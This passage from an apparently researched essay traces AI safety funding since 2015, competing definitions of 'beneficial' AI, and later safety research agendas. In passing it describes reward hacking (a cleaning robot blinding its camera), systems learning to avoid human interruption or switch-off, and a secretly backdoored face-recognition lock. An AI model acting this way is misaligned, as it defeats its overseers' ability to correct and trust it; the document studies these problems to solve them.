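Applicants had until 1 March to send a short summary, a draft budget and a CV. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million. Expert reviewers picked roughly the strongest quarter, and the applicants they chose had until 17 May to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre. A panel settled the final allocations in late June, and the institute announced 37 winners on 1 July.

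The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the requests at $105 million and the awards at $7.1 million. About 12% of applicants therefore won a grant, or about half of those who reached the second round, but the winners received only about 7% of the money that all the applicants had requested. The second percentage is lower because the average grant was smaller than the average request:

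share of money granted = share of applicants funded × (average grant ÷ average request)

7% ≈ 12.3% × ($192,000 ÷ $350,000)

The winners may have asked for less than average, so the panel did not necessarily cut budgets by almost half. The total awarded is also slightly uncertain. The individual grants in the annual report add up to $6.7 million, but the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now lists a total of $6.5 million, which would be 6% of the amount requested.

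More than a fifth of the money, $1.5 million, went to a centre for AI strategy led by Nick Bostrom at Oxford. By the end of 2016 the centre had hired a policy researcher, Miles Brundage, and its parent, the Future of Humanity Institute, had released three papers on AI strategy, according to the institute's *Annual Review 2016*. The median grant was $125,000. AI Impacts, a project that studies when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow, received $49,310. Together with $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, this was enough to fund one part-time researcher until September 2016.

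Musk's contribution to the round could not exceed $6 million. The other $1.186 million came from Open Philanthropy, a funder created by GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. Its staff had followed the competition from the start to see whether good proposals would go unfunded. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes Open Philanthropy's relationship with the institute as awkward, because the institute was both a partner in judging the proposals and an organisation asking for money. The institute gave Open Philanthropy an estimate, based on a poll of its reviewers, of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than they had expected from the estimate, but they still thought that $6 million was too little to fund all the good ones.

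### How the rules shaped the choice

Musk required the institute to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted the same amount each year, so this made short projects hard to fund. If the panel had given $500,000 of the first year's money to one-year projects, it would have had $1.5 million a year for three-year projects, and $1 million of the $6 million would have gone unspent. Open Philanthropy's money could pay for shorter projects without this problem. Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, also suggested that some applicants spread a one- or two-year budget over a longer period, and many of them agreed.

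The institute also pushed budgets down. Its original call had suggested $100,000 to $500,000 per project, but in a later email to finalists it predicted a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and a higher rate still for $100,000 ones. "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget", it wrote. Of the 32 ordinary project grants, 10 were under $100,000, and the largest, for Stuart Russell's work on teaching machines human values, was $342,727.

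Universities usually keep part of a research grant as overhead, to pay for buildings and administration. The institute capped this at 15% and told applicants that its grants would therefore pay for more research than federal grants of the same size. The cap left more of the money for research, but some applicants didn't know whether they were supposed to negotiate it with their universities.

Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds. GiveWell suspected that long proposals, small grants and pressure on budgets had made applying seem not worth the effort, but it never asked those who withdrew, and the applicants who told it they were considering withdrawing all stayed in. GiveWell also thought these withdrawals might partly explain why the winning projects included relatively little deep learning. Another possible reason is that the Future of Life Institute's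 *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) ruled out paying for computing facilities. Some grants did support work on deep learning, such as $121,642 to Fuxin Li at Georgia Tech to study when a deep network would be wrong. The shortage of such projects was unfortunate because progress in deep learning was a large part of why AI researchers had begun to worry.

These rules probably favoured researchers who could do useful work with a small sum, such as theorists, philosophers and people who already had a laboratory running. That is a reasonable way to spend $7 million on a young field, but it differs somewhat from choosing the most important items on the priority list. Nobody published a ranking of the proposals that would show how much the two differed.

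### What Open Philanthropy reported in 2017

A year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*. Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the priorities document and helped run the competition, had since become Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risks. The review sorts many of the projects into groups.

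| Group | Projects | Open Philanthropy's opinion | Without the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the field's growth | 4 | Particularly likely to help | No estimate |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Might have funded them directly | Unlikely to have happened |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Unlikely to have funded them directly | At least some somewhat likely to have happened |
| Effective altruism community | 8 | Perhaps a minor benefit from linking them with the other projects | Similar work somewhat likely |
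| Rationality training | 2 | Likely to be valuable | No estimate |

The 13 projects in the first two rows make up about a third of the 37. Dewey had little confidence in these judgements because Open Philanthropy had not evaluated the projects in depth. The groups add up to 29, so at least eight projects received no such judgement, and more if any project was counted in two groups.

The review separately estimates which projects Open Philanthropy's money had made possible. About eight had been "below the bar" for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. In 2015 GiveWell thought the competition was very unlikely to fund the extra projects without Open Philanthropy's grant. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was less sure, because the panel might have funded some of them anyway by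 giving other projects less.

Open Philanthropy also tried to work out what its staff and advisers had contributed. One adviser, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 first-round proposals. Ten advanced, probably because of Amodei, and four eventually won grants. Lempel helped design the final budgets of some projects, and Open Philanthropy thought that roughly ten of them would probably have lost some value without his help. He believed the benefits of taking part justified the grant, but was less confident that they justified his time.

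Open Philanthropy repeated the Future of Life Institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops as a rough sign of how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety. Both figures appear in the institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), but the report's list of publications has 42 entries, including preprints, a working paper and a technical report that a journal had yet to publish. The grants paid for 15 workshops, and most of the 87 were events that grantees only attended or spoke at.

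Some of the papers addressed the priorities directly. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind described a way to keep human interruptions from influencing what a system learns by trial and error, so that it doesn't learn to avoid them. Russell and colleagues worked on machines that cooperate with a person to find out what the person wants. Other papers were less closely related to safety. Stefano Ermon's group at Stanford, for example, published several on faster or more reliable ways to calculate probabilities, which could make many kinds of AI system more dependable.

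Five papers on the list came out at AAAI's main conference in early 2016, about six months after the grants started. Conferences select papers months in advance, so the researchers had probably done much of that work before they received any money.

### The National Science Foundation call

Open Philanthropy thought the programme's main value was its effect on the field. Its best example of this was an NSF call for proposals on systems that monitor and assess themselves, for which Russell persuaded the agency to use language similar to the institute's own call. If a small private programme can change what a government agency asks for, that influence could eventually have a larger effect than its grants.

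The evidence that the programme did this is weak, though. Hector Munoz-Avila, the NSF programme director, had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had also played a part. The letter might have had the same effect even if Musk had given no money. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether interest in the programme had encouraged the US defence agency DARPA to fund research on AI systems that explain their decisions, but had no specific information to support this. It was more confident that the field had benefited from a workshop the programme supported at a major machine learning conference in 2016.

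### Work that researchers would have done anyway

Open Philanthropy had also become "somewhat more concerned" that some applicants might be relabelling their existing work as safety research.

The institute had anticipated this in its list of frequently asked questions, where an imaginary applicant wants to "repackage" a mainstream AI project for the competition. The institute called this "fishing for money" and wrote that it would not fund such proposals, or renew any it had funded by mistake. Applicants also had to explain how the project fitted into their current research and list all their other funding. A committee was to review each multi-year project annually.

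A rule like this is hard to enforce. A researcher who has spent ten years proving things about software is well qualified to verify AI systems, and their proposal will naturally resemble their earlier work. Reviewers would have to judge whether the applicant will now choose different problems, which the applicant knows much better than they do. Relabelling existing research isn't always a waste, since some of it was already useful for safety and short of money. It does harm when the funder counts the project as additional effort on a neglected problem.

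The small budgets probably made relabelling more likely. Open Philanthropy was somewhat surprised that many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. A professor who can't hire anyone with a grant has little choice but to spend it on work the laboratory is already doing. The institute also paid for multi-year projects with a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for grantees to plan new hires.

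It is unknown how common relabelling was. Open Philanthropy gave no number and mostly avoided naming projects, so as not to damage anyone's reputation unfairly. Its concern is still worth taking seriously, because the funder had access to the proposals and the panel's reports and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

### How much the review can show

Open Philanthropy reviewed a programme it had helped to fund and run, and the institute's staff read the review before publication. Open Philanthropy gave the institute another grant in 2016, partly because the earlier work had impressed it, as its *Future of Life Institute general support* explains. It gave a further $626,000 from 2017 to 2020. GiveWell disclosed in 2015 that one applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy, and that five had links to the Future of Humanity Institute, which had previously employed an analyst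 who took part in decisions about the grant.

Open Philanthropy's review is fairly critical, which makes it easier to trust despite the conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy doubted that it would have funded the policy projects itself, and thought its money had probably added relatively little to the programme's wider effects. The conflicts may still have softened some judgements, but the lack of anything to compare the results with is a more serious weakness.

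The panel rejected roughly half of the second-round proposals, apart from any that applicants withdrew. Some of the rejected applicants presumably found other funding and did the research, and someone could have asked them. Suppose four of the eight best rejected projects had gone ahead and done fairly well. If the eight lowest-ranked funded projects would have fared the same without a grant, Open Philanthropy's $1.186 million produced two extra successes instead of six, at $593,000 each instead of $198,000. This comparison would be rough, with only eight projects on each side, but it would at least address what the grants changed.

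Six of the eight projects below the bar went fairly well, but Open Philanthropy gave no such figure for the 29 above it, which would have allowed a useful comparison. The panel had chosen skilfully if nearly all 29 did well, but if they did no better than the eight, its ranking was of little use near the cut-off, and a larger budget might have funded more projects of similar quality. The first-year reports could have provided a rough answer, although grantees wrote them knowing that their next payment depended on satisfactory progress.

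The review also came early, because the last grants were due to run until August 2018 and Open Philanthropy mainly hoped for benefits to the field over many years. GiveWell had warned in 2015 that it did not expect to know with confidence how far the projects were succeeding.

### What happened to the grantees later

In January 2017 the grantees presented their progress at a two-day workshop in Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) counts another 33 papers by grantees that year and 118 conferences and workshops in which they took part. These figures again measure output, and they don't separate work the grants paid for from work the grantees were doing anyway.

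The Future of Life Institute announced a second competition in December 2017. In 2015 it had expected later rounds to concentrate on the areas that proved most successful, but its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) gives a different reason for the choice of topic. Many other organisations had begun to fund AI safety, mostly for short-term problems, so the institute would now support research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at all mental tasks. It chose the topic because others were neglecting it, which it could judge without knowing whether the first grants had worked.

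The second round was smaller, and its grants were harder to win. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams requested $47 million, and ten of them (about 6%) received $2 million (about 4% of the amount requested). The institute kept the 15% overhead cap and repeated its ban on "fishing for money" word for word.

The list in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) shows that two of the ten winners, Ermon and Owain Evans of Oxford, had also received grants in 2015. Evans had worked from the beginning on how machines could learn what people value. Ermon's first project aimed to make probability calculations reliable, and his second aimed to align AI systems with human values. The first grant may have drawn him further into safety research, as the funders had hoped, or he may have adapted his proposal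 to a narrower call.

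## Attempts to define "beneficial" (2016–2022)

The 2015 priorities document called for beneficial AI but did not formally define it. Researchers have since proposed several definitions. Depending on the definition, AI is beneficial if it gives people what they want, follows principles that people have agreed on, advances a list of social goals, or does what a fair procedure would choose. The choice of definition matters to funders as well as engineers because it affects which research looks worth paying for.

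### Giving people what they want

A designer who can't write down the right goal could instead build a machine that learns it from a person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, turned this idea into a mathematical game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The Future of Life Institute was one of their funders.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) argues that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot only watches a person, has two flaws. First, a robot that adopts the goals it observes may end up wanting coffee for itself, when it should want its owner to have coffee. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because the robot never learns where the spare coffee is or what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the heating plate too long.

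In the new game, a human and a robot act together. Its formal definition is:

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- A^H and A^R are the actions available to the human and the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and what both players do.
- Θ is the set of things the human might want, and θ is what this human does want.
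- R is the reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ.
- P₀ gives the probabilities of the starting state and of θ.
- γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Only the human knows θ, but both players receive the same reward. The human therefore gains by teaching and the robot by learning, although neither behavior is programmed in.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to a human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. When θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, she gets 1.02, and the robot concludes that she likes staples, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gets only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 at the start, she raises the total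 from 46.92 to 51. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not account for this kind of teaching, because it assumes that people do whatever is worth most to them at the time.

### When a machine should ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from the same group, used a simpler game to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. For example, a travel assistant might find a non-refundable flight and estimate a 70% chance that booking it would be worth $40 to the user and a 30% chance that it would be a mistake costing $60.

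| Assistant's choice | Good booking (70%) | Bad booking (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | $40 | −$60 | $10 |
| Ask first | $40 | $0 | $28 |
| Switch itself off | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Asking is worth $18 more than booking, the next best choice. With a user who always decides correctly, the general formula for this advantage is:

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

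where U is the value of the action to the user. Here it gives the smaller of 0.7 × $40 and 0.3 × $60, which is again $18. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either way. Such a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because being switched off tells it that the action was a bad idea. The model charges nothing for asking, though. If answering cost the user more than $18 in time and annoyance, the assistant should just book.

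The result also weakens when people make mistakes. If the user answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 28 − 46e dollars, which beats booking as long as e is below 39%. If the assistant is instead 95% sure that the booking is good, booking is worth $35 and asking is worth 38 − 41e, so asking is better only if the user errs less than about 7% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err less when more is at stake, but they find the same trade-off. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

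*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version of the problem in which the human communicates a preference and the robot uses machine learning to estimate the rest. If the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. That uncertainty is not sufficient, since a self-driving car that is slightly unsure of the route might still be right to ignore a toddler trying to switch it off. The practical danger is a machine that is overconfident about what people want.

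Stuart Russell, who worked on both games, built a general proposal on them in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the proposal's three principles. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Russell notes that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that machines would be uncertain about the world, but mostly kept assuming the machines would know their objectives exactly.

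This is hard to put into practice, partly because it takes so much computation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a method that reduces the computation by an exponential factor and no longer requires the human to be rational. They could then solve larger versions of the game, though these were still far simpler than daily life.

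### Preferences that change, conflict or do harm

The most serious problem for this definition is that AI can change what people want, whereas the 2016 game treats their preferences (θ) as fixed. Russell's example is social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks learn to make people more predictable. Suppose a news feed satisfies a user's present tastes 60% of the time, but could give him a taste for outrage over a month and then satisfy that 90% of the time. If his later preferences count, the manipulation was beneficial, but if only his original ones count, the feed should also ignore changes he is glad of, such as learning to enjoy opera.

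Russell lists this as an open problem. A related result partly addresses it by showing that an uncertain machine will generally avoid disturbing features of the world whose value it doesn't know. Designers could try to extend this caution to people's tastes, but any useful adviser changes people's minds, so designers would still have to decide which influences are acceptable.

Preferences also conflict. A person who wants the biggest house on the street can be satisfied only if the neighbours have smaller houses, and some people want others to suffer. Russell acknowledges that a machine serving many people needs some way to compare their preferences, which the two-player game doesn't provide. Researchers have since studied games with several humans, but someone still has to decide how much each person's preferences count.

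In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) doubts that preferences deserve so much authority, even with a single user. People want things that harm them, and people who have been deprived may have learned to want less. Gabriel, who worked at DeepMind, compares six things AI could be aligned with, which give quite different results. Suppose a man with a gambling problem tells an assistant to get him £500 by Friday. An AI that followed his instructions literally might sell his car, while one that understood his intentions would know he wants to keep it. An AI that followed the preferences his behaviour reveals might place a bet. Full information and better reasoning might not help, because he could know the odds and still want to gamble.

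An AI that served the interests of a user in debt would help him with his debts. But stealing might also be in his interest, so Gabriel argues that AI needs moral principles that protect other people while leaving users considerable freedom. The difficulty then lies in choosing those principles.

### Agreeing on principles

The Future of Life Institute brought researchers from universities and companies to Asilomar from 3 to 8 January 2017, together with experts in economics, law, ethics and philosophy, according to its *Our history*. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they arrived at the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Before the meeting, the organisers collected opinions from existing reports, condensed them into a list, surveyed the attendees and revised the list heavily. Small groups at the meeting then proposed new principles and rewrote old ones,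 sometimes producing several competing versions. In a final survey, attendees said which versions they supported, and the organisers kept those with at least 90% support.

This threshold is demanding, but it applies to each principle separately. If every principle had exactly 90% support, attendees would have rejected an average of 2.3 principles each, so possibly nobody accepted the whole list. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and 90% of attendees may be a small minority of the people AI affects.

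The opening principle sets the goal of research as "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence" (quoted from a California resolution on LegiScan), but doesn't define it. The next principle is more useful to a funder because it calls for investments in AI to come with funding for research on its beneficial use, including research in economics, law and ethics. However, it gives no amount, and its sample questions resemble those of 2015. California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018.

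The usual objection to such principles is that they are too vague to guide anyone, and the signatories' comments support it. One principle, "Capability Caution", advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but disliked the hint that superhuman AI might come soon, which he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that. Although both men endorsed the principle, they would presumably have funded very different research.

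Some vagueness was probably unavoidable. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, called the meeting a standard-setting exercise "in a field that has no cohesive identity", as quoted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*. Other groups had the same trouble. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, discussed by Gabriel, found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what these words meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little representation.

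National constitutions are also vague, but the Asilomar principles had no equivalent of the courts that make constitutions specific one case at a time. Later projects have tried to make principles more usable in other ways. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) derives written principles for training AI from people's reasons and values as well as their preferences. It then evaluates the principles themselves on qualities such as clarity, coherence, fairness and consensus, whereas most alignment projects evaluate only the trained model. This can expose a badly written principle, but a clear and popular one may still be wrong.

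Another remedy is to narrow the scope. A second Asilomar meeting, in April 2026, covered only nuclear and biological security. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) report in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* that the conference secretariat adopted the principles based on deliberations among more than 100 experts. Specialists can be more precise about a narrow field, but their principles don't help a funder choose between biosecurity and unemployment.

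### Using a list of social goals

The United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030 are a detailed list of things that governments already agree would be good. They include ending poverty and hunger and protecting the oceans, and they contain 169 more specific targets. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) searched for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each target. The team included Max Tegmark, who had helped write the 2015 priorities document.

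The researchers served as the experts themselves. For each goal, one or more of them searched the literature, and a colleague not involved in the search then challenged the results until they agreed. A single published study was enough to link AI to a target, though they found several for nearly all targets. They accepted laboratory studies and official reports as well as real-world applications, but not educated guesses or media stories.

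They also produced a stricter set of figures that accounted for the quality of the evidence. A study with strong data and widely applicable results counted as 1, and a speculative one as 0.25. Each target received the score of its best study in each direction.

| Goals | Targets AI could help | Weighted by evidence | Targets AI could hinder | Weighted by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 67 (82%) | 77% | 31 (38%) | 25% |
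| Economy | 42 (70%) | 55% | 20 (33%) | 23% |
| Environment | 25 (93%) | 85% | 8 (30%) | 12% |
| All | 134 (79%) | 71% | 59 (35%) | 23% |

The two totals add up to 193, so AI could both help and hinder at least 24 of the 169 targets. Ending extreme poverty is one of these. Satellite images and AI can show where poor people live, but AI may also raise the qualifications that jobs require.

The table does not show that AI does more good than harm. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that researchers and companies prefer to publish positive results, and that harms may take longer to discover. Many of the positive studies used prototypes or small datasets in laboratories. The count also gives every effect equal weight, so a better way to spot oil spills counts as much as a cure for hunger would.

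For a funder, the bigger problem is that the list gives no way to weigh the goals against each other. It doesn't specify how much progress on poverty would justify a given amount of damage to the climate, for instance when a useful AI system needs a lot of electricity. Vinuesa and colleagues themselves call the goals a political compromise that may not capture how targets interact. Six years later, *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026) still found that research often looked at AI's contribution to individual goals in isolation. Goh and Vinuesa (2021), in *Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals*, supported adding an eighteenth goal on digital technologies. That would draw attention to the subject, but it would also add another goal to weigh against the rest.

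The best reply is that a list can show what is neglected without ranking everything on it. Vinuesa and colleagues found only a handful of examples of AI applied to the goals in countries without strong AI research, and urged funders to support work on local problems there. A systematic review from February 2026, *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, linked 44.4% of the uses it found to the goal on industry and innovation, 27.2% to health, and none to poverty, gender equality, water, energy or life on land. Vinuesa and colleagues had found that AI could help with every target on poverty, water and energy. The review considered only direct effects, which may explain part of the gap, but evidence that AI could help with a goal is a poor guide to whether people will use it for that.

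### Choosing by a fair procedure

Gabriel doubts that anyone will find a moral theory that everybody accepts. Even if someone discovered the correct theory, reasonable people would remain unconvinced, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on them. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could regard as fair and considers three ways to find them.

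One way to define "beneficial" is to look for principles that people already share, even if their reasons differ. Human rights are the obvious candidate, with support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the most widely supported rights mostly forbid things, such as violence, so developers and funders can't use them to decide what to pursue. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

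Another way is the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would want safe AI and probably some human control over it. They might also insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off, since any of them could turn out to be in that group.

People could also vote, but voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three equal groups are choosing between research on jobs, security and health. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers security, then health, then jobs, and the third prefers health, then jobs, then security. Two thirds of voters then prefer jobs to security, two thirds security to health, and two thirds health to jobs. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can always produce a consistent result while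 meeting a few conditions that seem mild.

Someone must also decide who votes and on what, and people may disagree about that as much as about the principles. Gabriel accepts this but replies, following the economist Amartya Sen, that no system is perfect and people have to design workable ones. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes efforts to draw up principles with representative samples of the public or with the communities AI affects most. *Positive Alignment* also cites a 2025 paper by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling on alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality because even a fair procedure can endorse a serious injustice, as many societies have done.

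### Kitcher's ideal deliberation

The philosopher Philip Kitcher had already applied a similar idea to research itself in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He calls science "well-ordered" if it pursues the research that ideal citizens would choose. According to Henry Richardson's review of a later book by Kitcher, that book rejects both leaving science to answer only to its own standards and letting an uninformed majority control it.

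Dale Jamieson's review of the 2001 book, *Science's Social Responsibility* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002), describes how citizens would choose a research agenda. Citizens with different interests learn about the possible research and one another's needs, and revise their preferences. They decide which problems matter and how much, and impartial experts estimate the chances of solving them. A neutral arbitrator uses these priorities and estimates to draw up several possible agendas, and the citizens vote on them.

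Kitcher wants real institutions to produce roughly the research this discussion would have led to, without actually holding it. The main example is health, where critics claim that only 10% of medical research money goes to the diseases that cause 90% of the world's disease burden. In *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, Reiss and Kitcher (2009) propose a "fair-share" principle, under which each disease would receive research money in proportion to the suffering it causes.

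The deliberation Kitcher describes never happens, so nobody learns its result. *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* (Larroulet Philippi, 2019) compares it with Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose from a short list of principles, and philosophers still dispute what they would pick. Kitcher's citizens have to represent everyone, including people not yet born, and settle the entire research agenda. Even the fair-share principle doesn't follow from the procedure, because the citizens might instead give priority to the worst-off or spend equally on each disease. Jamieson similarly suspected that Kitcher had mistaken his own opinions for the outcome.

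Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, adds that an imaginary vote, unlike a real one, doesn't educate citizens or let them govern themselves, and that people are bad at predicting which policy it would favour. Fernández Pinto (2015), in *Commercialization and the Limits of Well-Ordered Science*, argues that Kitcher also takes too little account of how commercial science has become, a complaint especially relevant to AI.

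Kitcher replies that critics confuse an ideal with the means of reaching it, and that reforms without an ideal are "leaps in the dark". But as Sen points out, people can often recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection looks like. Keren thinks that neglecting the diseases of the poor would fail any plausible test of equality. So Kitcher's ideal is hardly needed in the clearest cases, and in the difficult ones nobody knows what it implies. It is more useful as a reminder to ask whose interests a real panel has left out.

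### One grant under different definitions

Suppose a funder of beneficial AI can afford one of three projects. The first would use AI to find a hair loss drug that 2 million people would each pay $100 for. The second would look for a better tuberculosis drug for 1 million patients who can each afford $20. The third would detect oil spills at sea and would have no paying customers.

| Definition of "beneficial" | Project | Reason |
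|---|---|---|
| Satisfies preferences, measured in money | Hair loss | People would pay $200 million, against $20 million for the tuberculosis drug |
| Satisfies preferences, measured by their strength | Probably tuberculosis | Patients want to survive more than others want hair |
| Follows the Asilomar principles | Any | All three could count as "beneficial intelligence" |
| Advances the UN goals | Tuberculosis or oil spills | The goals cover both and don't rank them |
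| Follows the fair-share principle | Tuberculosis | It causes far more suffering than hair loss, and the principle covers only diseases |
| Would win an ideal deliberation | Unknown | Nobody can hold the deliberation |

The preference-based definition gives two answers because it doesn't specify how to compare different people's wishes. A company would probably choose hair loss research without considering definitions. Vinuesa and colleagues expect money to go to the most profitable AI projects unless someone intervenes, so a charity or government that wants different research has to state its goals more specifically than "beneficial".

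Definitions also affect which research on AI itself seems urgent. If benefit means satisfying preferences, a funder has good reason to support work on how machines can learn those preferences, such as Russell's 2015 project. If it means following a fair procedure, the money might be better spent on studying how to consult the public.

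## Disagreement over which problems come first (2016–2025)

The 2015 priorities document listed both self-driving cars and superintelligence without ranking them. Later agendas were narrower, and they differed in which problems they left out.

### Three research agendas

In 2016 much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Most of the six worked at Google Brain or OpenAI. They looked for problems that machine learning researchers could already run experiments on and that would matter more as AI improved. They illustrated five of these with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

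- **Avoiding negative side effects:** the robot should do its job without damaging things nobody mentioned, such as a vase in its way.
- **Avoiding reward hacking:** it shouldn't earn its reward through a trick, such as switching off its camera so that it sees no mess.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should behave well even if people can rarely check its work, for example by throwing away sweet wrappers but keeping lost phones.
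- **Safe exploration:** it should try out new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Robustness to distributional shift:** it should recognise when its surroundings differ from those it trained in, such as a factory instead of an office, and still act safely.

Side effects show how a distant worry can become an experiment. A superintelligent machine with a narrow goal might destroy whatever the goal doesn't mention, and a robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase for the same reason. Designers can't list every possible vase, so they might penalise all change:

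reward = task reward − λ × d(s, s₀)

Here s₀ is the state of the room at the start, s is its state now, d measures the difference between them, and λ sets the size of the penalty. But the penalty would also give the robot a reason to stop people from moving the furniture. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, but suddenly standing still can do damage too, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on whether d counts something like a spinning fan as no change or as constant change.

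*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presented simple simulations, set in small grid-shaped worlds, for testing algorithms on several of the five problems. Two standard learning algorithms learned to maximise the reward they were given, but failed where that reward differed from what the designer wanted. This was expected, since neither algorithm was designed to handle the difference.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economics, but their paper covered only accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared the terms used in AI safety with real failures. They found that these terms described a range of the problems, but that a fuller account also had to consider the people and organisations around the system.

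Two of the six, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, later helped write a broader agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It emphasised long-term risks and rare, extreme events, favoured problems that more capable AI would make worse, and sorted them into four areas. Robustness covers attacks and unusual situations, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down. Monitoring includes finding hidden behaviour, for example in a face-recognition lock secretly trained to admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Alignment concerns human values that are hard to specify, and "systemic safety" means using machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks. Unlike the 2016 list, the agenda pays considerable attention to deliberate misuse of AI.

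Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, went further and made human extinction their explicit subject. They knew of no other technical agenda that discussed it at length. They preferred preventing extinction to "beneficial AI" as a goal because people can agree more easily on what extinction is, and on avoiding it, than on what benefits humanity.

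Most technical research on catastrophic risk had concerned one person giving instructions to one machine. Critch and Krueger argued that this situation would not last, because other people would want a share in any powerful system and competitors would copy it. Many systems that each work as intended could then do harm together, as trading programs did in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Several of their 29 research directions concern such interactions. One looks for economic roles in which nobody has a reason to replace a person with a machine. In their illustration, a business owner starts a blog and hires a marketing firm to design the layout, then lets the firm choose the headlines and finally write every post. Critch and Krueger don't rank the 29 directions, and they describe how each could backfire.

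### The case for starting from present harms

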